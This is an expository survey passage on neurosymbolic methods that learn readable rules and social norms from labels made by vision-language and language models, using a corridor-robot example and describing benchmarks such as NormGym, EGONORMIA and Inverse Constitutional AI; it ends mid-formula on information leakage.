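Across the five datasets, the average gain per model ranged from 5.5 to 13.5 points. Much of the gain came from CLEVR-Hans3, which consists of computer-drawn blocks and has only three tasks. Without it, the average gain was about 4 points. The largest loss was 7.8 points, for the model Kimi-VL on COCOLogic.

The gain came from the search rather than from describing the images in a fixed format. When the researchers gave the same descriptions back to the VLMs and asked them to find the rule, the models did no better on average than with direct prompting. Chen and colleagues had similarly found that an exact rule beats a language model reasoning over nearly the same labels.

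Reasoning at length before answering narrows the gap with program search. GPT-5, a 2025 model, scored 78.5 percent on COCOLogic and 65.0 percent on CLEVR-Hans3 at high reasoning effort. A version without reasoning but with program search scored 81.8 and 68.3 percent and used far fewer tokens (the word pieces that models read and write). These were single runs, and one of the open models did better on COCOLogic with reasoning than with search.

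The search also made better use of additional examples than direct prompting, which did not improve as the number of images grew. For "carry surfboard", one model with 20 examples found the program "someone is holding something", which fitted 96 percent of them. With 100 examples, it found "holding a surfboard or standing with a surfboard".

On Bongard-OpenWorld, Wüst and colleagues blame the losses on wrong verdicts in the data. In a task about tomato dishes, for example, the negative examples include an obvious tomato dish. A VLM that states a loose rule in words can ignore such a mistake, but a search that ranks programs by accuracy favors those that fit it. With six examples on each side, a single wrong verdict can change which program ranks first. The observer's verdicts in the corridor would cause the same problem wherever observers disagree about what is rude.

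### Editing the words and the questions

People can change the system between steps, and Wüst and colleagues tried this in two ways on the computer-drawn blocks.

With one model, the programs sometimes used the colors red and gold, which have nothing to do with the hidden rules. In one task, a program about red objects and gold metal cylinders fitted 19 of the 20 examples by coincidence. The researchers deleted "red" and "gold" from the word list and reran the search, which raised performance by 13.3 percent.

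With other models, the programs seldom included size, although size was part of the rules. The words "small" and "large" were on the list, but the VLM often left them out when it described an image. The researchers added a direct question to the language about whether an image contains a given object that is small compared with the others. With this change, one model reached 96 percent accuracy, against 73 percent in the main comparison.

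The first fault was visible in the programs, since "red" has no obvious place in a rule about cubes and spheres. Finding the second required comparing the descriptions with the word list, because a program does not show which words were missing from its input. The people making the edits also knew the hidden rules. Someone trying to discover a norm would have to decide without that knowledge whether "carrying a box" is a coincidence or part of the norm.

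On COCOLogic, about 13 percent of Kimi-VL's descriptions were malformed, typically because the model repeated list items without closing the list. The system repairs such lists automatically, but the repaired ones often contain less information and may include things that are not in the image.

The instructions can also cause wrong labels. In one worked example in the prompt for describing objects, the image shows a table and a cup, both on the object list. The example gives an empty list as the correct answer because neither object has any of the listed properties. A VLM that follows this example will label "there is a cup" false for an image of a cup with none of those properties. A person can find this problem by reading the prompt, but not by reading the program.

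The system also cannot refer to the same object across several statements, which limits its use for spatial relations. In the corridor, the VLM would have to judge "walking between" as a single action word, because the program could not work it out from where each person stands.

### Symbols that the images support

A simpler way to get a vocabulary is to give a language model only the name of a class and ask what to look for. The results can be true but useless. For basophils, a type of white blood cell involved in allergies, an earlier system called Symbol-LLM produced the symbol "presence of allergic response", which a picture of a single cell cannot show. For satellite images of dense housing, it produced "high demand for housing".

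In *Concept-RuleNet* (Sinha, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), a VLM first lists what is visible in a sample of training images from each class. A language model proposes symbols based on these lists and joins up to three of them with "and" to make a rule for the class. It then estimates how well the visible features support each rule and discards rules that score 0.7 or lower.

Unlike program search, the standard version has no step that checks whether a rule is false for the other classes. For example, "has a nucleus" would have strong support in images of one type of white blood cell, but it would fit every other type equally well. An extended version adds symbols from the other classes that should be absent, which raised accuracy by one or two points on average.

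To classify a new image, a VLM gives the probability that each symbol is present. A rule scores as high as its least probable symbol, and a class as high as its best rule. The system then mixes this score with the prediction of a VLM that classifies the image directly:

final score = (1 − λ) × direct prediction + λ × rule score.

In one example, the direct prediction gave "basophil" 0.48 and another cell type 0.52, while the rules gave "basophil" 0.95. With λ = 0.5, the value used for blood cells, the final score for "basophil" is about 0.72, and the system correctly chooses it. The rule shown to the user contributes to that decision, but half the weight goes to the direct prediction, which comes with no explanation. If the direct prediction had strongly favored the other cell type, the system might have chosen that type even with the same rule and rule score.

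Relying more on the rules did not remove this dependence. On satellite images, the direct prediction alone was right 41 percent of the time. The mixture reached 57 percent with λ = 0.7, but only 48 percent with λ = 0.9.

On average, the system beat Symbol-LLM by about five points. Its symbols were also more often present in the images, although a VLM made that judgment too. Accuracy was still low on harder data such as blood cells, where no version got more than 22 percent right, so most of the readable rules there accompanied wrong answers.

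### Definitions that a program can run

Some new predicates are defined exactly in terms of old ones, so no model has to label them. In *ADVENT* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes such definitions in Prolog, a logic programming language, and a Prolog system runs each one on examples.

Their test data were poker hands. To keep the models from using what they know about poker, the researchers disguised each hand as a train with five cars, where a car's shape stood for the suit and its load for the rank. The learner had to find rules for nine types of hand, from one pair to royal flush, using only predicates for which cars a train has and for each car's shape and load.

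The language model gets five positive and two negative examples and proposes predicates. If a definition does not run in Prolog, the model gets the error message. Prolog then applies the working definitions to a sample of examples and reports the results separately for the positive and negative ones. For the poker hand "one pair", a model first proposed a predicate about cards of the same suit, but the report showed that this was also true of negative examples. After seeing the suits and ranks side by side, the model proposed "two different cards have the same rank". After at most three rounds, a conventional logic learner searches for a rule with the new predicates.

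A trial counted as a success only if the learner found exactly the right rule. The percentages are averages over seven language models.

| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| Logic learner alone, cards in any order | 0 of 9 types |
| Language model proposes, nothing checks | 58% |
| Language model criticizes its own proposals | 73% |
| Prolog runs the proposals | 80% |

The logic learner failed on its own partly because it could not state that the two matching cards must be different cards. Self-criticism was less reliable than running the code, and one model fell from 62 to 49 percent when it reviewed its own work. Success fell from 80 to 67 percent without predicates from earlier tasks.

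The language model and the logic learner divided the work well for the straight, which is five cards in a row. The language model defined it as a hand with no repeated ranks whose highest rank is four above its lowest. This definition misses 10, jack, queen, king and ace, because the ace is numbered 1 in the data. The logic learner added a second rule to cover the missed examples.

These rules can be read in full, and a poker player who reads the one learned for one pair will see the problem at once. It requires only that the hand have two different cards of the same rank, which is also true of three of a kind and a full house. The rule still counted as correct because the negative examples for each type came only from lower-ranked hands, and no hand below one pair has a repeated rank. A corridor learner would make the same kind of mistake if its only polite clips showed people walking alone.

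However, the cards were given as perfect facts, whereas in a corridor a VLM would supply the facts. Prolog can show that a definition separates the examples, but not that the facts are correct. Definitions are also limited to existing predicates, so "a talker waves the passer-by through" cannot be defined unless the vocabulary already includes a predicate for raised hands.

### A name is a guess about a meaning

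Logic learners could invent predicates long before language models existed, but they gave the predicates names like inv1. For example, a learner given only the predicates "mother" and "father" might define inv1 so that X is inv1 of Y if X is the mother or father of Y. It could then define A as a grandparent of B if A is inv1 of C and C is inv1 of B. A reader has to work out that inv1 means "parent".

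In *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models*, Gentili, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) give such rules to several language models and ask them to name the predicates. Each model answers three times and picks its best suggestion, and then four models score the candidates. On textbook examples about families and arithmetic, the larger models found most of the right names, but small models often failed.

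One predicate meant that one number is a divisor of another, as 3 is of 12. Most models named it "divisible", which reverses the relation, and the models acting as judges rated the wrong name higher. The fourteen human judges chose the right one. For the predicate that meant "parent", however, four of the fourteen mistakenly gave "ancestor" full marks and another four gave it half marks. On a set of real rules about chemical compounds, the researchers could not tell whether the suggested names were meaningful and considered the attempt unsuccessful.

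Renaming a predicate changes what readers expect the rule to do, but not the rule's results. A wrong name can therefore be worse than a placeholder like inv1, because readers who see inv1 at least have to look up the definition. In a logic program, anyone can use the definition to check whether a name like "ancestor" fits, for example by testing whether the predicate holds for a great-grandmother.

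A symbol learned by a neural network, like "symbol 3" in the earlier example, has no definition to check a name against. Suppose a VLM looks at twenty frames in which the symbol is active. All twenty show a third person between two talkers, so the VLM suggests the name "interrupts a conversation". But "three people within a meter of each other" may fit the same frames. A correct name should also fit other frames, so the way to test it is to find frames where the two readings disagree, such as three friends chatting in a close huddle. If symbol 3 is active there, the name is wrong. More frames like the first twenty would not reveal this.

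### Questions asked of texts

For texts, the new predicates are usually yes/no questions that a language model answers. Three recent systems generate such questions from examples sorted into classes and combine the answers in different ways.

*ACT* (Grari, Arni and colleagues, 2025) builds a decision tree in which a text's answer to each question determines the next, until the text reaches an end point that assigns a class. To find each question, the system starts with a generic one that asks whether the example belongs to the positive class, without saying what the class is. A language model describes how the texts that the question sorted correctly differ from those it sorted wrongly, and another step uses this description to rewrite the question. After ten or twenty rewrites, the system keeps the version with the lowest Gini impurity, a measure of how mixed the resulting groups are. It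 then repeats the process within each group.

The impurity of a group is 1 minus the sum of the squared class shares. For example, 20 written reports from the corridor, 10 rude and 10 fine, have an impurity of 1 − 0.5² − 0.5² = 0.5. If the answer to "Does someone pass between two people who are talking?" is yes for all 10 rude reports and 2 fine ones, the "yes" group has an impurity of 1 − (10/12)² − (2/12)² ≈ 0.28 and the "no" group has 0. The average impurity, weighted by group size, is about 0.17. Within the "yes" group, the question "Does one of the talkers wave them through?" could then separate the 2 fine reports from the rude ones and bring the impurity to 0. A tree can represent an exception this way, as a further question on one branch.

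Impurity alone cannot keep out evaluative predicates. "Does someone behave rudely?" would also bring it to 0, in a single step.

Grari and colleagues tested the method on five sets of texts with four small language models. With the best settings, the trees were 4.7 points more accurate on average than the strongest method that only optimizes a prompt. They did less well on descriptions of symptoms from possible tuberculosis patients, where the new method was right 72.8 percent of the time on average and 82.3 percent with the best language model. A traditional tree that looks only at which words occur was right 78.8 percent of the time. The new trees used five symptoms that medical sources also list and missed four others. A typical decision took about three questions, so a patient or doctor could dispute each answer.

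*Rule Forest* (Griffin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) predicts by a vote over yes/no questions that a language model writes. The main task is to predict from a short profile which startup founders will build very large companies; only 1.9 percent of them did. The language model sees batches of 20 labeled founders and writes 10 questions for each batch, such as "Does the founder have experience in venture capital?" This produced 240 questions, of which only 62 were really different. A model then answers every question for every founder. The system ranks the questions and predicts success if the answer to at least T of the top N is yes.

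Every question counts equally in the vote. There are few successes from which to learn a separate weight for each question, and a method that did so was no more accurate than the plain vote. About one in ten of the founders selected by the vote succeeded, compared with one in fifty overall. This rose to about one in six when an expert added a handful of questions, such as whether the founder had sold an earlier startup for over $50 million. The researchers kept the founders used for writing questions out of the test data, so the questions could not just describe the people they were tested on.

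A vote is easier to read and edit than a tree, but it handles exceptions poorly. Suppose the questions are whether someone passes between talkers, whether nobody waves and whether someone runs, and two yes answers are enough to label a report rude. A report of someone running down an empty corridor would be labeled rude, because someone runs and nobody waves. The system also counts a missing answer as "no", so a founder whose profile leaves out a degree gets the same label as one who never earned it.

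### The same model in both jobs

The third system for texts, described in *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi, 2026), uses Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, both to write ten yes/no features and to label every text with them. Logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight, then predicts the class. Over 15 rounds, the model is given the texts the classifier got wrong and how much each feature contributed, and it replaces the weak features. The system keeps a new list only if it improves accuracy on the training data.

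| Task | Model classifies directly | First list of features | List after 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 89.7% | 82.7% | 81.3% |
| Emotions in online comments | 38.7% | 34.7% | 41.0% |
| Credit risk | 50.7% | 65.3% | 69.0% |

Each test used only 100 texts and was repeated over three random splits, so differences of a few points are weak evidence. The credit result is clearer. When the model judged applicants directly, it called about 80 percent of them risky, although only half were. Judging by average accuracy alone, the task would have seemed merely hard. The feature-based classifier made balanced predictions.

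The credit features are also easy to verify. Most are thresholds on numbers in the credit report, such as more than 40 percent of available revolving credit in use, and a few lines of code could compute them without a language model. For an emotion feature such as "Contains casual dismissal or eye-roll language", the system accepts the model's answer and has no other way to check it.

Using one model to write the questions and answer them has an advantage, because a model is likely to write questions that it can answer consistently. Pix2pred, the robot system described earlier, also uses one VLM for both. But if the model misunderstands what a feature means, the mistake can affect both the question and the answers, with no second model to catch it. Choosing features by final accuracy can make this problem worse.

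Suppose a model labels 100 angry comments and 100 calm ones for the feature "addresses someone in a hostile way". Read strictly, the feature might be true of 40 angry comments and 5 calm ones. Used alone to detect anger, it would classify 135 of the 200 comments correctly, or 68 percent. If a comment's overall tone influences the model's labels, the model might instead mark the feature true for 80 angry comments and 8 calm ones, which would raise the number classified correctly to 172, or 86 percent. The selection step will favor the second set of labels, although at least 40 of its 100 labels on angry comments are wrong. A person reading the feature list sees the same description in both cases, with a larger weight in the second.

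Labeling with a different model would expose some of these errors, but not those both models make. Butler and colleagues used only one model and left tests of others to future work. They warn that a badly calibrated labeler can corrupt otherwise transparent logic, and recommend measuring the accuracy of the features separately from that of the final classes.

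## Have such systems learned social norms?

Such systems have learned social norms only in part. No system appears to have used a foundation model's labels to learn an explicit social norm from raw video of people, though researchers have built the parts separately. One method learns norms in temporal logic from behavior, but someone has to supply the propositions. Several benchmarks test whether models recognize or follow norms in a scene, but they don't produce readable rules. A few systems perform nearly all of these steps on text, but the rules they learn are about how a chatbot should answer people.

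### Norms from behavior, with the propositions supplied

The method of Kasenberg and Scheutz comes closest to a norm learner for the corridor. It scores a formula by its violation cost, the smallest number of steps one would have to delete from an episode to make the formula true. Later steps count for less. If someone stands between the talkers (p) for three steps, the violation cost of G not p is about three. To compare people with random behavior, the method subtracts the violation cost of a random walker.

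Counting the steps that violate a rule makes the method less sensitive to scattered label errors than counting the clips with no violations would. If the labeler wrongly marks p as true in 2 percent of frames, a 50-frame clip of someone who never walks between the talkers would have about one violating step. A random walker who spent a tenth of the time between them would have more than five, so G not p would still stand out.

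Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the method in two toy worlds. In one, an agent tries at every step to reach a good state and succeeds one time in a hundred. The intended norm is "always be in the good state". When the method used only the states that occurred, 18 of 20 runs returned the formula "always false", which fitted the failures as well as the intended norm did. When it also used the agent's actions, all 20 runs found the intended norm. The corridor example has the same difficulty. Someone who steers round the talkers but gets jostled into the gap is still following the norm, and a labeler that reports only positions would miss this.

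In the other world, a robot vacuums a room and recharges its battery. The search never returned the formula that generated the behavior, because shorter ones such as "the room always eventually becomes clean" scored better. A run took about nine hours when the method used actions, although the world had only 77 states. The method also assumes there are no other agents, so as it stands it cannot learn most social norms.

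Once an agent has norms in this form, people can discuss and change them. In *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (2019), a user asks an agent in plain English which rules it broke and why. To answer a "why" question, the agent works out what it would have done otherwise and compares how well each course of action follows the norms. The user can also add or remove norms, either actually or hypothetically. Each norm must consist of one G or F applied to a list of facts, so the corridor exception would have to become one of those facts, as in G not (p and not MayPass). Discussing or changing the norms does not change what the labeler counts as p.

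For traffic, people have mostly translated written rules. Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke (2024), in *TR2MTL*, use a language model to turn them into metric temporal logic, which puts time limits on the operators. The rule that a car must signal before overtaking becomes

G(overtake(ego, other) → P[0,t] turn_signal(ego)),

where ego is the car itself and P[0,t] means "at some point in the last t seconds". The method names its predicates without labeling anything. Some names are easy to turn into a test, such as turn_signal. Another, keep_braking_speed_limit, requires the car to be slow enough to react to traffic regulations, and the formula leaves open how slow that is. Manas and colleagues note that drivers also differ on what a "safe distance" is.

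### Learning a norm by watching others

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can learn a place's norms as people do in a new workplace, by watching who meets with disapproval. A newcomer enters a simulated place such as a café, where six to ten characters each have their own goals and one hidden norm applies to everyone. Anyone who breaks the norm gets a red X for one step. The 50 norms are deliberately arbitrary, such as not using one exit door or queuing in a zigzag, so a model cannot rely on norms it already knows. The newcomer also receives everyone's exact position, which removes nearly all of the labeling problem.

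After 200 steps, the newcomer has to complete new tasks without any violations. Claude Opus 5 managed this in 55.3 percent of episodes and GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0 percent. When the experimenters told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, it succeeded in 90.7 percent, so it could follow most norms but often failed to work them out. People reached 88.0 percent, but this overstates typical human performance because it takes the best performance on each of 25 norms.

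The models learned most from their own violations, less from other characters' violations, and almost nothing from watching others comply. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred a rule that nobody may move within six cells of a member of another group. It kept the rule while other characters made 173 such moves without a penalty, and dropped it only when it received a penalty itself.

A symbolic learner that requires a perfect fit would have dropped that belief at the first of the 173 moves. Li and colleagues did not test such a learner, but their benchmark is suitable for doing so. Real corridors are harder to learn from because disapproval there may be late, hard to see, or absent.

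### What models recognize in scenes

The best-known video test is *EGONORMIA* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a set of 1,853 multiple-choice questions. Each question shows a clip filmed from a person's own viewpoint and asks what that person should do next, and why. In one clip, a hiking partner is stuck in mud. Keeping a safe distance conflicts with helping, and the right answer is to get to dry ground first. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose both the right action and the right reason 53.7 percent of the time, compared with 92.4 percent for people. Always giving the same answer would score 25.3 percent.

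Rezaei and colleagues read the models' written reasoning on 100 tasks and attributed more than 70 percent of the errors to reasoning about norms and less than 25 percent to perception. This favors having a model do the labeling and a symbolic learner handle the norm. However, the count may understate errors about spatial relations, because a reader of the models' reasoning will notice an invented object more easily than a passer-by described on the wrong side of someone talking.

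A multiple-choice score also doesn't measure how well a model labels propositions. A model can choose the right action by eliminating the other four, even if it has misread part of the scene. The test doesn't measure the false positive rate for any proposition, which matters because a single false detection of p in a long clip makes the clip appear to violate G not p. Each answer is a judgment about what someone should do, which is what the rule learner is supposed to work out.

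*SocialNav-SUB* (Munje, Tang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing a labeler. It uses 60 scenes that a robot filmed on a university campus, with the people numbered and a view from above added. Models and at least five human raters per scene answered questions about where everyone was, how they moved, and whether and how they interacted with the robot. A model's score is the chance that its answer matches that of a randomly chosen rater.

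| Who answers | All questions | Questions about interaction |
|---|---|---|
| The most common human answer | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Hand-written rules over people's positions | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Best model (o4-mini, 2025) | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| One person, on average | 0.60 | 0.62 |

The best model did about as well as a single annotator, and simple rules over tracked positions did slightly better. The low agreement between people matters more for rule learning. Two people gave the same answer to a question about interaction only 62 percent of the time, so no labeler can match everyone's judgments. Some of this disagreement is probably due to carelessness in an online survey, since people agreed even less often about plain spatial relations (56 percent).

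*NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested the newer models GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro on 550 simulated everyday tasks, such as crossing a road or fetching an object, that an agent can complete politely or rudely. The instructions did not mention the norm. The models reached the goal in 67.4 percent of trials and followed the norm in 24.7 percent. The researchers then varied the extra text given to Gemini 3 Pro.

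| Extra text | Goal reached | Norm followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 21.6% |
| Five general norms from a database | 83.6% | 24.5% |
| Broad category, such as "traffic rules" | 78.9% | 43.5% |
| Hint from a small model that looks at the scene | 74.2% | 50.2% |
| Description of the relevant facts, without the norm | 67.5% | 67.1% |
| The norm itself | 74.9% | 70.4% |

Describing the relevant facts helped almost as much as stating the norm. The model had evidently learned the norms but did not recognize when one applied. However, a person wrote those descriptions and so had already decided which facts mattered.

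A description written without the norm in mind helps much less. In tests by Rezaei and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 39.8 percent with the video, 21.0 percent with another model's general description of the scene, and 17.7 percent with neither. Rule learning therefore depends on the proposer to include the decisive fact in the vocabulary.

### Text, where most of the pipeline exists

Researchers have built text-based systems that learn or apply written principles without needing visual perception. These principles concern what a chatbot should reply, a narrower subject than social norms in general.

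OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) describes an early system with explicit propositions. These were statements people wrote about a reply, such as that it contains an apology, that it refuses, or that it is judgmental. A language model graded each one yes or no. Written rules ranked replies as ideal, less good or unacceptable, depending on which propositions held. The system then fitted weights so that a weighted sum of the grades reproduced the ranking, and that sum became part of the training reward. People supplied the vocabulary and the ranking, so the system learned only the weights. The grading prompts took several rounds of rewriting, and the choice of grading model made a large difference.

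*Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) addresses the problem of rules that do not apply to the text at hand, such as a rule about animal protection and a conversation about cybercrime. Forcing a "yes" or "no" in such cases gives an arbitrary label. The system therefore lets both probabilities fall when a rule is irrelevant, and uses P(Yes) − P(No) as the score. A relevant rule with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05 scores 0.85, while an irrelevant one with 0.06 and 0.04 scores 0.02. A corridor labeler needs a similar method, because "a talker waves the passer-by through" has no sensible answer in a clip with no talkers.

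People wrote the propositions in OpenAI's system. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a five-step method to recover principles from pairs of chatbot replies, each with a record of which reply a person preferred.

1. A language model looks at each pair and the person's choice, and proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
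2. A program groups principles with similar wording.
3. It keeps one principle from each group.
4. The model applies every remaining principle to every pair, voting for the first reply, for the second, or "not relevant".
5. The program discards principles that vote wrongly more often than rightly, and those that are relevant to less than 10 percent of the pairs. The best few form a "constitution".

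This covers proposing, labeling and selecting by fit. The last part differs from rule learning because no formula combines the principles. A language model reads the whole constitution and chooses a reply, so it also decides what to do when two principles conflict. The 10 percent limit would delete a principle that covers a rare exception, just as the limits in pix2pred could delete the wave.

Findeis and colleagues tested the method on ordinary preferences and on the same preferences with every choice reversed. GPT-4o agreed with the ordinary preferences about as often without a constitution as with one. It agreed with the reversed preferences 27 percent of the time without a constitution and 66 percent with one learned from only 65 pairs. With 324 pairs, the figures were 34 and 61 percent. GPT-3.5 Turbo, given the same constitutions, did no better than chance on the reversed preferences,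 so the effect of the principles depended on which model applied them.

They also caution that a principle can fit people's choices without being anyone's reason for making them, and that several constitutions may fit equally well. A fitted principle can still reveal a habit. Across 7,490 pairs from one dataset, the principle "provides a numbered list format" applied to 18 percent of the pairs and matched people's choice in 72 percent of those.

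A successor, *From Constitutions to Control* (September 2026), computes the reward as a weighted sum of rubric scores instead of relying on a free reading of a constitution. A model scores each reply on up to 329 rubric items, and the weights are fitted to rankings of the same replies. With two of the three model families tested, this reward agreed with neural reward models about as often as those models agreed with each other. In these experiments, however, the model in training both scored the items and ranked the replies. The weights therefore describe the model's own preferences, and they reflect people's norms only through what the model had already learned from people.

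### When the norm is already in the label

A predicate that already contains the verdict, like Polite(x), has an advantage in both size and fit. Suppose the vocabulary includes "someone behaves rudely" (r), and the labeler and the observer agree on what is rude. Then G not r fits every clip, even the one where Ana waves Chen through. It has three nodes, while the rule with the exception, (G not p) or ((not p) U w), has eight, so the learner will choose G not r. Improving the labeler only makes that choice more certain.

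Any point a reader might dispute, such as whether one talker may give permission for both, is then decided inside the model that labels r. By contrast, a person can agree that "someone passes between two people who are talking" describes what happened and still deny that it was wrong.

That difference suggests testing any proposed predicate by checking whether two people who disagree about the norm can still agree on the label. For example, one could ask twenty people whether they mind others cutting through a conversation, have them all label the same clips, and compare how often pairs who share a view and pairs who don't agree on the labels. The figures below are invented.

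| Predicate | Agreement, same view of the norm | Agreement, different views |
|---|---|---|
| passes between talkers | 92% | 91% |
| stands close to talkers | 70% | 69% |
| behaves rudely | 90% | 55% |

The middle row shows why low agreement alone proves little. People disagree there because "close" is vague, which has nothing to do with the norm, and a definition such as "within one meter" would help. High agreement also proves little, since people from one office may agree almost perfectly on what is rude because they share the same norm.

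The test wrongly passes the label "most people here would object", because somebody who doesn't mind being interrupted can still predict that colleagues do. Yet the rule "never do what most people here would object to" is as empty as G not r. The label fails if we also ask whether a newcomer who does not yet know the norm could apply it. Newcomers can see someone pass between two talkers, but they can't tell whether most people would object until they have learned what the rule was supposed to teach them.

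Reversing the verdicts, as Findeis and colleagues did, would automate this check. An experimenter could relabel the corridor clips according to an invented norm, for example that people must pass between talkers instead of going round them, and run the pipeline again. The learner can find the new rule if the vocabulary includes p, but with only r it can't find a rule that makes sense, because the labeler still applies the old norm. The arbitrary norms in *NormGym* would serve the same purpose.

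Perhaps no finite list of gestures and distances captures rudeness. If so, rules that drop evaluative predicates such as "rude" will misjudge some cases that any colleague would get right. A designer who only wants the robot to behave acceptably might reasonably prefer the model's judgment. But G not r would then add nothing to asking the model directly, though it would look like a rule that somebody could check.

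### Predicates that fall in between

Many useful predicates mix description and judgment. Often a neighboring one carries less of the norm.

| Predicate | Where people with different norms would part | More descriptive substitute |
|---|---|---|
| x is in the way | who has a claim to the space | x stands on y's planned path |
| a consented | what counts as consent | a waves, nods or says "go ahead" |
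| the car keeps a safe distance | how much risk is acceptable | the gap is at least two seconds |
| the reply is judgmental | whether the user deserved criticism | the reply criticizes the request |
| the reply is too long | how much detail is useful | the reply is longer than the other |

OpenAI's propositions already include the repair in the fourth row. The proposition is named "judgmental", but the grader's definition is about language that criticizes the user's request. Two people can agree that a reply does this even if one of them thinks the user deserved it. In the fifth row, Findeis and colleagues found a principle favoring the reply that is "overly lengthy and lacks brevity". It matched people's choices slightly more often than chance, at 57 percent on one large dataset. But someone who chose the longer reply presumably did not find it overly long. The neutral predicate "longer"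 would describe the same pattern without the criticism.

"Consented" is the hardest of the five to label, and the corridor example requires it. Suppose Ana steps back half a pace as the robot approaches. One colleague sees an invitation, and another sees somebody avoiding a collision. They agree that she stepped back but disagree about whether that counts as permission, which is a question about the norm of consent. If the VLM labels Consented(Ana, robot) directly, its label implies an answer to that question, and the answer may vary from clip to clip.

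The alternative is to label the wave, the nod, the words and the step back separately, and to state in the rule which of them count. People can then argue about the list. But this takes four labels instead of one, and the list misses any gesture nobody thought of.

### Whose norms the labels reflect

Every evaluative label reflects somebody's norms, and it is hard to say whose norms a foundation model's labels reflect. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) compared several models with 555 people, and every model made smaller errors than at least 96 percent of them. A model's label of "rude" may therefore match a group's general opinion better than a randomly chosen member's label would. However, the labels leave out minority views within the group, and the result may not hold for other groups.

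The clearest evidence comes from *VideoNorms* (Varimalla, Xu and colleagues, 2025), in which Gemini 2.0 Pro watched 15-second clips from four US and four Chinese television shows. For each clip, it named a norm that applied, labeled the behavior as following or violating it, and gave its evidence. Three annotators who had grown up in the culture shown then checked every field and changed 18 to 26 percent of them for the US shows and 42 to 53 percent for the Chinese ones.

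Part of the gap may come from the annotators, since all three agreed on 54 percent of the US items but only 14 percent of the Chinese ones. Much of that disagreement seems to have been about which norm was at stake. Where annotators agreed on the norm, they mostly agreed on whether the behavior followed it, scoring 0.89 for a US legal drama and 0.95 for a Chinese workplace drama on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. So a stated norm makes labels more consistent, although the annotators were editing a model's suggestions, which may have pulled them toward the same answers.

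This disparity can distort comparisons between countries. *Cultural Compass* (2026) uses an automatic pipeline to detect norm violations in chatbots' replies and reports the rates by country. If such a detector is more accurate for one country's norms than for another's, some of the difference in rates will come from the detector. Test sets have the same limitation. All the annotators for *EGONORMIA* were from the United States, so a model that follows a different country's etiquette would lose marks for answers that are correct in that country.

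Descriptive predicates reduce this problem but don't remove it. In much of East Asia, people beckon with the palm facing down, which an American may read as "go away." A labeler that learned "waves through" mainly from American video could record a refusal when Ana gave permission. The robot would then be wrong in one office even though the rule (G not p) or ((not p) U w) was right for both.

A system that learns from a group also learns its bad habits. *LoSoNA* (2026), which tests how well chatbots adapt to the local norms of a group conversation, lists adaptation to harmful local norms among its risks. If everyone in a corridor walks between two people who are signing, because they don't recognize it as a conversation, a robot trained on recordings of them will learn to do the same. If the vocabulary includes a predicate for signing, the exception for signers could at least appear explicitly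 in the learned rule, where someone could remove it.

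## Does a readable rule over model-made labels explain the decision?

The robot in the corridor stops short of two people and waits. Its rule is G not p (never pass between people who are talking), and its log records that the labeler returned true for p on the planned path. An engineer can explain the stop with the rule and the label, and anyone can confirm that together they require the robot to wait. But if a visitor asks why the labeler returned true, the engineer has no comparable explanation.

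### What a reader learns from the rule

Take the longer rule with the exception for a wave, (G not p) or ((not p) U w). Suppose the system calls a clip rude, and the trace has p true at step 3 and w false at every step. A reader can work out by hand that

- only p and w affected the verdict, although the trace also records when the passer-by reached the far end;
- the clip would have counted as fine if w had been true at step 1, 2 or 3;
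- if the verdict is wrong, then the labeler reported a crossing that did not happen, or it missed a wave, or the rule itself is wrong.

All of this follows from the definitions of the operators, without another query to any model.

Stein and colleagues traced a wrong answer to a single wrong label. The task showed a picture of colored blocks and asked for the material of a green cylinder that was the same size as a yellow metal cube. Gemini listed the objects and their properties, and a program computed the answer from the list. The program answered "rubber", but the cylinder was metal. Gemini had listed it as rubber, and the program had worked correctly. If Gemini had answered directly and written out its reasoning, the error would have been harder to trace, because the written reasoning may not match how the model reached its answer.

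People who find a wrong entry can change it and rerun the program. They can also edit the program, as Wüst and colleagues did to remove irrelevant colors.

### What the rule leaves open

The list does not explain why Gemini labeled the metal cylinder as rubber. Stein and colleagues note that the material is hard to tell from the picture, but that is a human guess about the cause, not something the system recorded.

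Marra and colleagues call such a system interpretable only if its symbolic part is small enough to follow and its neural and symbolic parts give the symbols the same meaning. Formal guarantees also depend on the second condition. For example, a shield is a program that blocks any action that would break a formal rule. A shield for G not p blocks every path for which the labeler returns p, so it protects only conversations in which the labeler recognizes p.

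A symbol's meaning can differ from its name because of plain error, leakage or a reasoning shortcut. The cylinder's label is a plain error, and so is the label "between" when a passer-by walks behind a talker but gets that label because of the camera angle. Anyone can see these mistakes by comparing the label with the picture, but leakage and shortcuts are harder to notice.

### A correct label that gives away the verdict

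A score can leak information about the verdict. Suppose a labeler scores clips for "someone is carrying a box", and four kinds of clip are equally common.

| Clip | Score for "carrying a box" | Label after rounding at 0.5 | Observer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| box, polite | 0.9 | true | fine |
| box, someone barges through | 0.7 | true | rude |
| no box, polite | 0.3 | false | fine |
| no box, someone barges through | 0.1 | false | rude |

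The scores are lower in rude clips, perhaps because people stand closer together in them and block the view. All four rounded labels are correct, but they don't help predict the verdict, because half the clips with a box are rude and so are half the clips without one. A learner that can set its own thresholds on the scores will still find a rule that fits every clip: "rude if the score is below 0.2 or between 0.5 and 0.8". Someone reading that rule would conclude that boxes decide what is rude.

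*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) puts this in terms of mutual information, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. Task leakage occurs when

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y),

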